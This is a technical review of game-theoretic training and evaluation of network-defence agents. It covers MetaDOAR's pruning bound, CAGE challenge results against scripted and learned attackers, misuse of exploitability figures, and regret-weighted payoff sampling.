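Membership in a set implies the opposite inequality, that an action's value is at most the set's maximum. Suppose the pruned set contains an attack worth 5, which is the best action overall, and doing nothing, worth 0. A policy that always does nothing satisfies the appendix's definition. Because the pruning loss is zero, the appendix version of the theorem implies that this policy is perfect, although it loses 5 at the first decision.

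The theorem in the main text avoids the problem by explicitly assuming that the policy takes the best action in $S(s)$. With that assumption the proof works, but it also removes the errors that come from learning. If the policy's choice can fall short of the best allowed action by up to $\kappa$, the same argument gives

$$G_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_{\max}+\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

An error of 0.05 in choosing among the allowed machines would then add 5 to the possible shortfall. The size of $\kappa$ depends on how well the critic and the search work, and nobody has a bound on that for a neural network.

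Lanier and Vorobeychik do not measure $\Delta_{\max}$ either, and an exact measurement would require $Q^*$ in every state. They argue that the pruning is reasonable because strictly dominated strategies, which are always worse than some alternative, receive no weight in an equilibrium. That argument would justify removing dominated actions, but the scoring model removes low-scoring machines, and acting on those machines has not been shown to be dominated.

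An evaluator could roughly estimate the loss by sampling states reached during play, using a critic trained on all the machines to find the best action with and without the cut, and averaging the difference in estimated value. The average would not bound the worst case, but a large one would show that the cut was removing important machines.

The ablation on $\alpha$ is the closest the paper comes to this test. On a network of 1,000 machines, average utility was 138.7 with $\alpha = 1$, 138.9 with $\alpha = 5$ and 135.1 with $\alpha = 50$. Lanier and Vorobeychik interpret the last figure as the result of keeping nearly every machine, but by their formula $\alpha = 50$ keeps at most 150 of the 1,000. Keeping 3, 15 or 150 machines therefore gave about the same result. This could mean that the other machines hardly matter, or that the learner cannot use them.

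### Results by network size

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* compares MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other methods. The five include two multi-agent versions of PPO and hierarchical methods that divide decisions between levels. Every method runs inside the same double oracle loop with the same number of training steps. The table shows the average utility per machine at the final equilibrium for DOAR, MetaDOAR and the best of the other five methods at each network size.

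| Machines | DOAR | Best of the other five | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 50.01 ± 25.00 | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
| 50 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 2.27 ± 0.63 | 2.97 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 0.96 ± 0.21 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

MetaDOAR has the highest average at every size, but each figure comes from only two random seeds. The round numbers in the full table suggest that the error bars are half the distance between the two runs. If so, the runs on ten machines scored about 0 and 50 for DOAR, 28 and 75 for MetaDOAR, and 25 and 75 for the best other method, so MetaDOAR and the best other method don't really differ at that size. MetaDOAR's lead is clear at 100 and 1,000 machines. At 10,000, its lower run scored about the same as the best other method's higher run.

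DOAR's score at 50 machines is more than a hundred times lower than at 100, which looks like failed training. Lanier and Vorobeychik took each method's settings from earlier work or tuned them on ten machines, and kept them for all sizes. This treats the methods equally, but settings that work well on ten machines may work badly on 10,000, and this may hurt some methods more than others.

Removing actions cannot improve an exact best response. DOAR had access to all the machines that MetaDOAR used and more, so if MetaDOAR's higher scores mean that its responses are better, DOAR's responses on larger networks must have been well short of the best. Pruning would then help by making the search easier for an imperfect learner. The bound does not capture this benefit because it compares MetaDOAR with a perfect learner.

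### What average utility measures

The scores are not a measure of exploitability, or even clearly of defence. To get them, Lanier and Vorobeychik average the attacker's and defender's utilities and divide by the number of machines. By the utility formulas in *CyGym*, the reward for holding a compromised machine is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender, so it cancels:

$$U_A + U_D = \text{finished work} + \text{attacker's action rewards} - \text{defender's action costs}$$

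The average can therefore rise because more work gets done, because the defender spends less, or because the attacker collects more rewards. In the first paper's ten-machine experiment, the attacker earned 1,328 and the defender −14.7, so the average of 657 came almost entirely from the attacker. A defence that reduced the attacker's payoff could easily lower the average.

Even in a simple game, a pair of strategies with a higher average payoff can be more exploitable. In the two-by-two commitment example from the first section, both players get 1 at the equilibrium. If the row player chooses $b$ and the column player $d$, the payoffs are 2 and 1, so the average rises to 1.5. But the row player could then gain 1 by switching to $a$, while neither player can gain by deviating from the equilibrium.

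Another problem with this comparison is that each method trains both the attackers and the defenders, so its score depends on the strength of its own opponents. A method that trained weak attackers would let its defenders finish more work. A fair test would give all the methods the same fixed opponent mixture and compare the payoffs of the responses they learn. Apart from sampling error, the response with the highest payoff would then be the closest to a best response.

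The scores also contradict the paper's description of the game. The paper defines a zero-sum game in which the defender receives $-r$ whenever the attacker receives $r$. The average of their payoffs should then be zero for every pair of policies, but MetaDOAR's average is positive at every size. The zero-sum definition is probably the error, because the experiments reuse CyGym's reward structure, which is general-sum, as Lanier and colleagues also describe it. The pruning bound still holds because it concerns one player's payoff against a fixed opponent. However, the game loses the zero-sum guarantee that an equilibrium caps the defender's loss against any attacker.

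The paper also includes a convergence plot for 1,000 machines. Average utility per machine rises for about three rounds and then stays close to 0.1, which Lanier and Vorobeychik take as evidence that the loop converges within a few rounds. But a flat payoff is weak evidence of convergence. In the bigger-number game, the payoff is zero in every round even though exploitability stays at its maximum until the end.

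The MetaDOAR experiments run the loop for 10 to 15 rounds. Lanier and Vorobeychik write that responses within epsilon of the best lead to an epsilon-equilibrium. As in the earlier proof, this also requires the final responses to gain little over the current mixtures, and stopping at a round limit does not ensure that.

### Speed and memory

The computational gains are easier to trust. With 10,000 machines, DOAR's search considers options for every machine, while MetaDOAR's considers options for only four. MetaDOAR still scores all 10,000, but each score takes only a short multiplication, and it recomputes a machine's vector only after something has happened to that machine. Building the payoff table takes about one to two milliseconds and 1.4 GB of memory, and both figures change little as the network grows. At 20,000 machines, the general multi-agent methods ran out of memory.

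MetaDOAR's advantage over DOAR itself is less certain. According to the paper's conclusion, MetaDOAR consistently has lower latency and uses less memory than DOAR. But the appendix describes it as typically on par with DOAR and one of the hierarchical methods, and significantly better than the two versions of PPO and another hierarchical method.

A fast but restricted attacker can still be useful for testing a defence. Any gain it finds is real, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that the defence holds, particularly against attacks that need more than three or four machines at once. An evaluator could use the saved time to train attackers with several values of $\alpha$ and one with no cut, and keep whichever gains most. Neither paper trains a fresh attacker against its final defence.

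## The CAGE challenges: measuring exploitability with a learned attacker

In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) trained new attackers against their final defences. They used the simulators from the CAGE challenges, a series of public network-defence contests run by The Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence research partnership. One new attacker more than tripled the loss of a defence that had looked finished for ten rounds.

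### Ranking defenders against scripts

In CAGE 2, the attacker starts with a foothold among the users' computers, which the defender cannot remove, and tries to reach and disrupt an operational server. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the penalties. At each step the defender loses 0.1 for every ordinary computer and 1 for every server on which the attacker has administrator access. It also loses 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server and 1 when it restores a machine. The best possible score is therefore 0. The BLine script is given the network's layout and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander has to explore.

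According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), each entry plays three fixed attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and its final score is the sum of its rewards. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) states that the aim is a defender that can counter numerous attackers. But entrants train against the same scripts used for scoring, so the contest rewards them for specialising against those scripts.

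The winners specialised against the scripted attackers. The first challenge's winner trained one policy against BLine, another against Meander and a third to choose between them. The CAGE 2 winner, from Cardiff University, included a "fingerprinting" function that worked out which script it was facing. Palmer and colleagues removed this function and retrained the defender on an even mixture of the two scripts. The retrained defender lost 14.7 points to Meander and 16.9 to BLine, compared with 13.8 and 16.6 for the original. Both versions are very good by the contest's standards, but learned attackers could exploit both heavily.

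CAGE 2 is still in wide use, which is why *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses it. In the later CAGE 4, five cooperating defenders protect a segmented military network for 500 steps, and attackers can enter when simulated staff open phishing emails. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the two CAGE 4 defenders with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The official evaluation fixes the simulator's random draws but not the defender's, and a single policy's average score over 100 episodes can differ by up to 14.9 points between evaluations, more than the 4.65 points between the top two leaderboard entries.

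Changing the attacker affects the results far more than this noise does. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which takes the same actions as the official script but with different probabilities. It attempts exploits more often, hardly explores once it controls a machine, and keeps returning to machines it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. Wrecker involved no training or search, so an optimised attacker could probably do more damage.

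### Several responders per side

Researchers began applying double oracle with learned responses to computer security in 2019. Liang Tong and colleagues used it to decide which security alerts analysts should investigate first. Taha Eghtesad and colleagues applied it to moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the network's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, who later worked on CyGym, co-authored both papers.

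By 2025 many learners for network defence had been published, and nobody knew in advance which would respond best to a given attacker. The multiple response oracles algorithm of Palmer and colleagues runs several learners for each player in each round and adds all their policies to the pools. It uses the best of these policies to test whether either player can still improve.

In CAGE 2, the defender was either the Cardiff entry, which uses PPO with a simplified set of actions, or the KEEP team's graph-based version of PPO, which represents the network as machines and connections. The attacker used PPO with a mask that rules out invalid actions. Its reward was the exact negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum.

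A full training run of 5 million steps took about a day, and the learners often made large improvements only after 2.5 million steps. To save time, Palmer and colleagues started each learner from an already trained policy and trained it for 1.5 million steps. They used either a generalist from an earlier run or, increasingly often in later rounds, a policy drawn from the player's current mixture. They also added the published graph-based defender to the pool at the start, so the algorithm could keep using it if it did well against the learned attackers.

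Adding several policies per round increases the computation needed to fill the payoff table. Palmer and colleagues call the table's growth exponential, but with four learners per side it is quadratic in the number of rounds, with 16 times as many cells as in ordinary double oracle. By round 100, each round would add over 3,000 cells. At 100 episodes of 100 steps per cell, filling them would take more than 30 million simulator steps, compared with 12 million for training the eight policies.

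They also prove that the extra policies strengthen the final mixture if it needs one that was not the best response in its round. The proof compares payoffs only against attackers already in the table, so a larger pool can still produce a mixture that is more exploitable in the full game, as in the three-policy example from the section on double oracle.

### Shaping rewards with earlier value networks

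Every round leaves behind the value networks that PPO trained alongside the policies, and Palmer and colleagues use them as hints for later training. If $V_k$ is the value network of the player's policy $k$ and $\mu_k$ is that policy's weight in the current mixture, the potential of a state is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_k \mu_k \, Z\big(V_k(s)\big)$$

where $Z$ subtracts the network's average value and divides by its standard deviation, because the scales of different networks are not comparable. The learner receives potential-based bonuses, which should cancel over an episode, as described earlier.

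The bonuses do not quite cancel in these experiments, because Palmer and colleagues set the discount factor in the bonus to 1, while their learners discount rewards by 0.99 per step. Summing the bonuses leaves a weighted average of the potential over the episode, minus its starting value. Since the potential is measured in standard deviations, this should amount to a point or two, compared with payoffs of around 30. It could still steer a learner towards a slightly worse policy, but it cannot inflate the reported payoffs, which use the original reward.

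### Ten quiet rounds in CAGE 2

Between rounds 11 and 20, neither player found a response that clearly improved on its current mixture. The attacker was earning 27.30 an episode. Measured exploitability was about zero, and a run with a fixed stopping rule might well have stopped at that point.

Palmer and colleagues then trained an attacker from random initial weights for 5 million steps. It earned 93.05 against the same defence, a gain of 65.75. The attackers in the previous ten rounds had trained for at least 15 million steps in total without finding this attack, so their failure had more to do with their initial weights than with the total number of training steps. Palmer and colleagues also concluded that the generalist was a poor starting point against a strong defence.

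Once the new attacker was in the table, the defender cut the attacker's payoff to 29.75 by reweighting its existing policies. The earlier estimate of the game's value, 27.30, had therefore been nearly right, but the mixture that came with it was badly exploitable. A network owner who deployed that round-20 mixture would have been exposed to the 93-point attack.

Palmer and colleagues then trained more responses against the mixtures from just before the end of the run. The table gives the defender's average loss per episode, so higher numbers favor the attacker. The final estimate of the game's value was 29.63.

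| Learner | Start | Steps and runs | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Pretrained | 1.5 million, ten runs | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Attacker | Random | 5 million, one run | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Graph-based defender | Pretrained | 1.5 million, ten runs | 38.3 | 29.8 |
| Graph-based defender | Random | 5 million, one run | 29.5 | 27.8 |
| Cardiff defender | Random | 5 million, one run | 31.2 | 30.3 |

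Shaping clearly helped the pretrained defenders, but its effect on the attackers was too small to be significant. The pretrained attackers did about five points worse than the others. Ten runs per setting gave a standard error of only half a point, but this made the average of a weak search precise without finding the better attacks.

The final defence contains only graph-based policies. In the mixture just before it, five policies had weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The clearest improvement was over the original published defender, which lost 117.82 to an attacker from round 2. That attacker took over a user's computer, learned the address of an enterprise server from it, and then held administrator access to the server for about 60% of the episode, repeatedly retaking it after the defender restored it. The final mixture loses only 21.96 to the same attacker because it checks and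 restores users' computers early, so the attack rarely gets further.

### The same method in CAGE 4

In CAGE 4, KEEP was the initial defender, and the initial attacker had trained against it for 5 million steps. KEEP lost 448 per episode to this attacker, more than twice its loss to the official scripted attacker. In the first round, with 2.5 million training steps per response, the best new attacker raised KEEP's loss to 492, and the best new defender lost 369 to the initial attacker. These gains of 44 and 79 mean the initial pair was far from equilibrium.

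The new defenders blocked traffic to the most valuable parts of the network more often, and KEEP's weight in the mixture fell to zero. The estimated value then barely changed, from a loss of 409 after the first round to 413 after five. Palmer and colleagues again trained attackers from random initial weights for 5 million steps, but these attackers stopped improving after 2 million steps and earned less than the existing mixture.

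Wrecker's result against KEEP casts doubt on how good these attackers were. KEEP lost 1,116 to Wrecker, a hand-written script, but at most 492 to attackers trained for millions of steps. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, switching to Wrecker would have gained 667 over the initial attacker, about 15 times the gain from the first round of training. The comparison is rough because Palmer and colleagues connected their attackers to the simulator differently. It also concerns KEEP rather than the final mixture, which may block Wrecker's route. Running Wrecker against that mixture would take very little compute compared with training another attacker.

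### An exploitability of −12.50

The poster *AI vs. AI*, by Ian Miles of the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, summarises results from the multiple-response framework. It defines exploitability as the change in the attacker's payoff when the attacker switches from its current tactics to those the defender finds most challenging. According to the poster, a value of zero or less means the attacker was unable to find an approximate best response. In CAGE 2, the defender's exploitability falls from 39.52 to −12.50, which the poster describes as a "132% reduction: red unable to win". In PrimAITE, another simulator of network defence, it falls from 0.01938 to 0.0036 against attackers found by a genetic algorithm.

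True exploitability cannot be negative. The attacker's current payoff is a weighted average of its policies' payoffs, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best response:

$$\max_a U_A(p,a) \;\ge\; \sum_a q(a)\, U_A(p,a) \;=\; U_A(p,q)$$

A true best response earns at least as much as the attacker's old mixture, because the attacker can always keep that mixture. If the new attacker $\hat a$ earned 12.50 less than the old mixture, it therefore earned at least 12.50 less than a true best response would. This figure puts no upper limit on how much a better attacker could gain over the old mixture.

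A negative figure can be misleading. Against the uniform guard in the three-gate game, an attacker who always goes to gate 2 earns 2.67 and could gain 0.67 by switching to gate 1. If a newly trained attacker settles on gate 3, it earns 2, and the measured exploitability is −0.67 rather than the true 0.67.

Palmer and colleagues argue in their appendix that negative values cannot occur, because the oracle's response must earn at least as much as the current mixture, which consists of policies the oracle has already computed. This would hold if the oracle compared its new policy with the old ones and returned the best. But a training run returns its final policy, which can be worse.

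A more negative gain can come from a weaker search for an attacker, so it is not necessarily a better result. In the table above, the gain over the final value of 29.63 is about −5 for the pretrained attackers and about −0.1 for the best attacker with a random start. Both faced the same defence, and the weaker search produced the lower gain. An untrained attacker would probably have produced an even lower one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain −12.50 if the poster's evaluations were like those in the paper, where the attackers' standard errors were below one point.

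"Unable to win" is also misleading because, under the paper's final CAGE 2 mixtures, the defender loses about 30 points an episode even though the attacker has no way to improve.

### What would support the charitable reading

On a charitable reading, the researchers searched seriously for a better attacker and found none, as in the "resource-bounded" equilibrium described in the first section. Palmer and colleagues make this claim carefully, describing their worst-case opponent as bounded by computing resources. The evidence for it in CAGE 2 is stronger in the paper than on the poster, because the paper's strongest final attackers matched or nearly matched the old mixture. If a search ends 12.50 below a payoff already available to it, there is no evidence that it can find good attacks, so its failure to find a better one means little.

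The round-20 mixture is a good test of the search because it has a known attack worth 93. Researchers could train ten attackers against it from different random starts and count how many find the attack. If nine do, the same kind of attacker failing against the final mixture is fairly strong evidence that no weakness of that kind and size remains. If only one does, ten failures in a row against the final mixture would happen about 35% of the time even if an equally hard-to-find weakness remained.

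The poster's figure would also be more convincing if it included the budget, the number of runs, and results from several kinds of attacker, including the scripts. The researchers should report the highest payoff among the new attackers and the old mixture, which would change the −12.50 to zero. If all the new attackers fall well short of the old mixture, they need more training before anyone uses them to judge the defence.

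### Other ways of training and testing

Two other projects from 2025 train both the attacker and the defender. *PoolFlip* builds on a game in which the two take turns seizing a shared resource, with a penalty for each seizure, and don't always know who holds it. Defenders trained with its version of PSRO did about twice as well as the baselines against a scripted attack left out of training. This is a better test than reusing the training attackers, but one unseen script can still miss the defence's worst weakness. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* trains both players at once to reach an equilibrium directly, without a separate search for best responses. Checking its result would still require training an attacker against the finished defender.

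Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained two kinds of attacker against frozen CAGE 4 defenders. The first was a PPO attacker that chose each action itself and trained for 4 million steps. The second used a small language model as a planner, which read a summary of earlier attacks and proposed a new strategy. Another model turned that strategy into code that changed the official script's priorities and probabilities, and the planner learned from a score based on events such as successful exploits. This method took about 1.2 million simulator steps. The table shows the defenders' average losses.

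| Defender | Official script | PPO attacker | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (the KEEP design, retrained) | 202 | 311 | 2,084 |
| H-MARL, version 3 | 133 | 272 | 850 |
| H-MARL, version 4 | 941 | 315 | 2,242 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 171 | 262 | 1,717 |

In the third row, the PPO attacker did a third as much damage as the script it was supposed to improve on. Measured against the script, the defender's exploitability would be −626, and by the poster's reasoning the attacker was unable to win. But the planner beat the script by 1,301 against the same defender. The PPO attacker could probably have learned to imitate the script, since it used the same actions and tracked the network the same way, but it did not learn to in 4 million training steps.

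The planner had a working attack to start from, and even before training it did more damage than the PPO attacker against all four defenders (counting only the runs in which its code worked). In CAGE 2, by contrast, pretrained attackers missed what one with a random start found. In CyberWheel, another simulator tested by Masukawa and colleagues, PPO cut the defender's reward from 4,575 to −66, slightly more than the planner, which cut it to 36. None of these methods is reliably the strongest, so withstanding only one of them is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

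The four defenders rank in the same order against the official script and the trained planners, so in this case the CAGE-style ranking identified the relatively better ones. Their losses were two to ten times higher against the planners than against the script. Each planner trained against a single frozen defender. In CAGE 2, a mixture of existing policies neutralised an attack that had tripled the defender's loss, so a mixture of these four defenders might hold up better than any one of them. Testing this would require training a new planner against the mixture.

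## Errors in the payoff table: regret-weighted sampling

PSRO trains an attacker against a weighted mixture of defences, and it gets the weights from a payoff table that it estimates by simulation. If the estimates are wrong, even a perfect oracle returns the best response to the wrong mixture.

Filling in the table also takes many simulator runs for each of its $n_D n_A$ entries, where $n_D$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of defender and attacker policies. Two pools of 14 policies need 196 entries, and adding one policy to each pool adds 29 more. Solving the finished table takes milliseconds. Lanier and colleagues therefore simulate only some of the entries and predict the others, which is safe only if errors in the predicted entries do little harm.

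### The standard bound

Let $\hat U_A$ and $\hat U_D$ be the estimated payoffs, and suppose that every entry is within $\tau$ of its true value. Let $(p,q)$ be an equilibrium of the estimated table. For any attacker policy $a$ in the pool,

$$U_A(p,a) \;\le\; \hat U_A(p,a)+\tau \;\le\; \hat U_A(p,q)+\tau \;\le\; U_A(p,q)+2\tau$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the table, and the middle step uses the fact that $q$ is a best response within it. The same argument works for the defender, so $(p,q)$ is a $2\tau$-equilibrium of the true table.

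Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove this bound in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* and calculate how many samples are needed to make $\tau$ small. One of their examples is a payoff table for Leduc poker, with three PSRO policies per player and 100 samples per entry. Payoffs range from −13 to 13. To be 95% confident that every entry was within 0.05 of its true value, they would have needed 886,000 samples per entry, or about 8 million for all nine entries.

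Small errors in the estimated payoffs can also create or remove exact equilibria, as *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out. Every true equilibrium is still a $2\tau$-equilibrium of the estimated table, but a solver that returns one exact equilibrium of that table may return a different strategy profile. In a general-sum game, the defender's loss can differ between the two.

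### An error that cannot matter

Consider a zero-sum game with three policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The estimated payoffs to the attacker are:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Defence 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Defence 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In equilibrium, each player mixes equally over the first two policies and the attacker earns 0.4. The attacker would earn only 0.1 by playing Attack 3 against the defender's mix, and the defender would lose 0.5 by playing Defence 3 against the attacker's mix.

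Now suppose that the last entry, where Defence 3 meets Attack 3, should be 1 instead of 0.5. The largest error is 0.5, so the standard bound is 1, which is the whole payoff range and so guarantees nothing. But the defender never plays Defence 3, and the attacker never plays Attack 3. An attacker who switches to Attack 3 still earns 0.1, and a defender who switches to Defence 3 still loses 0.5, so the mixtures are an exact equilibrium of the true table.

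Lanier and colleagues sharpen the bound by weighting each error by how often the opponent plays the policy involved. If $\Delta_A = \hat U_A - U_A$ is the error in the attacker's payoff, the attacker's gain from deviating within the table is at most

$$2\max_a \sum_d p(d)\,|\Delta_A(d,a)|$$

and the defender's gain is at most $2\max_d \sum_a q(a)\,|\Delta_D(d,a)|$. The proof is the one above with one change: the expected payoff of $a$ is an average over $p$, so its error is at most the average of the errors over $p$. In the example, the only error has weight 0 in both sums, so the weighted bound is 0.

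A tighter version keeps track of the sign of each error. Only two kinds of error can make a deviation more profitable than it looks. The table can underestimate the deviation, or it can overestimate what the player earns in equilibrium. For the attacker the bound is then

$$\max_a \big[-\Delta_A(p,a)\big] + \Delta_A(p,q)$$

The table below shows all three bounds for errors of 0.5 in different places.

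| Entry that is wrong | True payoff | Standard bound | Weighted bound | Signed bound | Actual gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 3, Attack 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence 3, Attack 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Defence 3, Attack 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Defence 3 is better than it looked. It loses only 0.25 to the attacker's mixture, and the defender would gain 0.15 by switching to it.

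Lanier and colleagues checked the bounds on 240 runs with known payoffs. The standard bound was typically 11.4 times the true exploitability, and the signed bound 2.3 times. Each of the new bounds contains $\Delta$, the difference between the estimated and true payoffs, although Lanier and colleagues conclude that the bounds need no access to the true payoffs. They acknowledge in their results that these bounds are diagnostics for games whose answer is already known.

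### How many entries an equilibrium depends on

Checking whether a player can gain by deviating requires only the payoffs of the current policies and of single-player deviations from them, a standard observation that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, also make. If the defender's mixture uses $s_D$ policies and the attacker's uses $s_A$, the number of entries needed is

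$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

In the small example, this count is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, which includes every entry except the one that could not matter. With 21 policies per player and two in each mixture, the count is 80 of 441 entries. If each mixture uses 12 policies, it rises to 360, and skipping the remaining entries saves little.

Once an analyst has simulated all these entries, errors in the remaining predicted entries cannot affect either player's gain from deviating. But the analyst doesn't know which policies the equilibrium uses until they solve the table.

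### Regret-weighted payoff sampling

Lanier and colleagues' method, regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), estimates which policies the equilibrium uses while it is still choosing what to simulate. Each time PSRO needs a table, RWPS does the following:

1. Describe each policy by a list of numbers that requires no simulation. For a neural network, the list can be the average and spread of its outputs on a fixed set of 32 probe states. The simplest alternative is an identity tag, which only tells policies apart.
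2. Train three small neural networks to predict both players' payoffs from the two descriptions. They learn from every entry simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds, and each gets a different random resample. Their average is the prediction and their disagreement $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty. With fewer than eight entries to learn from, a simpler model predicts payoffs from row and column effects.
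3. Draw 32 plausible versions of the table, each with a random fifth of the policies left out. Simulated entries stay fixed and the others vary around their predictions. Solve every version and average each player's mixtures.
4. Blend each average with a uniform mixture, which gets a weight of 0.25. Call the results $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$.
5. Score each unsimulated entry by $\tilde p(d)\,\tilde q(a)\,\hat\sigma(d,a)$.
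6. Simulate the entry with the highest score or, with probability 0.15, a random entry. Return to step 2 after each third of the budget.
7. Solve the table, using simulated payoffs where they exist and predictions elsewhere.

The score is high only for entries that are both uncertain and likely to matter. The method averages each player's mixtures separately before multiplying them, which widens the search. If one version of the table pairs Defence 1 with Attack 1 and another pairs Defence 2 with Attack 2, the search also covers Defence 1 against Attack 2 and Defence 2 against Attack 1, the entries that would show which version is right.

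### A certificate from simulated payoffs

The signed bound leads to a guarantee that an analyst can compute. Since only underestimated deviations are dangerous, the analyst can fill every unsimulated entry with the highest possible payoff for the player who might deviate. Let $U_A^{+}$ be the attacker's table filled in this way. With a chosen level of confidence, the attacker's gain is at most

$$\max_a U_A^{+}(p,a) - \hat U_A(p,q) + 2\zeta$$

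The defender's bound has the same form. The certificate is the larger of the two bounds, plus a small term if the solver's equilibrium is inexact. The margin $\zeta$ covers noise in the simulated averages. It is wider than an ordinary confidence interval because RWPS chooses what to simulate after seeing earlier results.

Suppose the analyst in the example has simulated every pair except Defence 3 against Attack 1. If the analyst fills that entry with 0, the best case for the defender, Defence 3 loses 0.25, so the certificate is 0.15 plus the noise margin. The formula also assumes that the analyst has simulated every pair of policies that can occur under the two mixtures. Otherwise, the analyst must fill the missing pairs with the lowest payoff when computing $\hat U_A(p,q)$, which loosens the certificate.

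The noise margin is the expensive part. The synthetic games have 21 policies per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.1 per episode. If the analyst simulates the 80 entries that matter in the easier games, the cost at 95% confidence is:

| Episodes per entry | Total episodes | Best possible certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1,280 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 8,080 | 0.10 |
| 408 | 32,640 | 0.05 |

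Simulating the full table at four episodes per entry takes 1,764 episodes, and it too can certify nothing better than 0.48.

Lanier and colleagues computed the certificate in 48 runs at four episodes per entry. It held every time, but it averaged 0.94 on two of the games and 0.52 on the third, while the true exploitability averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. A certificate of 0.94 leaves open a gain of nearly the whole payoff range. The certificate was loose partly because of the noise margin and partly because the final mixtures sometimes used policies the analyst had not planned for, which left some relevant entries at the maximum payoff. Repeatedly simulating the entries the new mixture needs and solving again removes the second problem after at most $n_D+n_A$ rounds.

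Part of the sampling goes toward estimating every entry accurately and separately, although the certificate depends only on each policy's average payoff against the opponent's mixture. An evaluator could estimate that average by spreading episodes over the opponent's policies in proportion to their weights. With 21 policies per player, this requires estimating 42 averages and the payoff of the mixtures themselves, instead of up to 360 entries. These episodes would be of little use once the mixture changed, so the method suits a final check better than the middle of a run.

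### Policies that look alike

Two attackers can behave identically on all 32 probe states and differently elsewhere. For example, both might explore the network in the same way, but only one acts effectively after reaching a domain controller, and no probe state includes that situation. Their descriptions are identical, so the neural networks in step 2 predict the same payoffs for both. If RWPS has simulated the weak attacker many times, it will predict with high confidence that the strong one is weak too.

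Lanier and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can avoid this trap if it uses only the descriptions and the payoffs simulated so far. Their proof runs any such rule on a game in which several attackers are exact copies of a weak one, then replaces a copy that the rule never simulates with a strong attacker that has the same description. The rule receives the same information as before, so it never simulates the strong attacker. The resulting defence is exploitable by an amount that does not shrink as the budget grows.

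The theorem is stated for any budget smaller than the whole table, but its proof needs an attacker that the rule never simulates. A rule that began by simulating every attacker once would find the strong attacker, because it beats every defence. The proof therefore works only if the budget is smaller than the number of attackers, or if the pool can grow beyond the budget. This can happen in practice, since in the largest tables of the synthetic experiments each player had 14 policies and the method could simulate about ten new entries.

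The random choices in step 6 ignore the descriptions, so they eventually reach every entry, but this may take a while. In a 14 by 14 table with nothing simulated yet, the first ten entries chosen for simulation have only about a 10% chance of including a random choice that involves a given attacker. On the ordinary synthetic games, random exploration made little difference to the results, and Lanier and colleagues report no experiment on a game with a trap.

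The repeated procedure for the certificate does not need randomness here because it simulates every attacker in the pool against the defences in the current mixture, regardless of the descriptions. It will therefore find a strong attacker that beats the mixture.

### Results on synthetic games

The main test runs 12 rounds of PSRO on two games, and each player's pool grows from 3 to 14 policies. In the first game, each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs, and its description reveals that quality. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three fields that the two players value differently.

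The table compares the average exploitability of RWPS and five alternatives over 16 runs, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Minimum-regret-first search tests deviations from the pair of policies that currently looks closest to equilibrium. Information-gain search simulates the pair expected to provide the most information. A simple baseline picks entries at random and fills in the rest with a single average value. Progressive sampling covers three algorithms that try to make the whole payoff table accurate, two from *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) and one from *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022). The last alternative simulates every entry.

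| Method | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random entries | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Every entry | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

RWPS used a third as much simulation as the full table. It was not measurably less accurate in the hidden-quality game, but the full table was clearly better in Colonel Blotto, where equilibrium mixtures use 12 of the 21 policies and so most entries matter.

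The progressive-sampling result is little evidence about how well those algorithms work, because they could not start on this budget. One of them begins with 294 episodes per entry, and the budget here covers about 64 entries at four episodes each. With a hundred times the simulation needed to fill the table once, the best of them did as well as RWPS.

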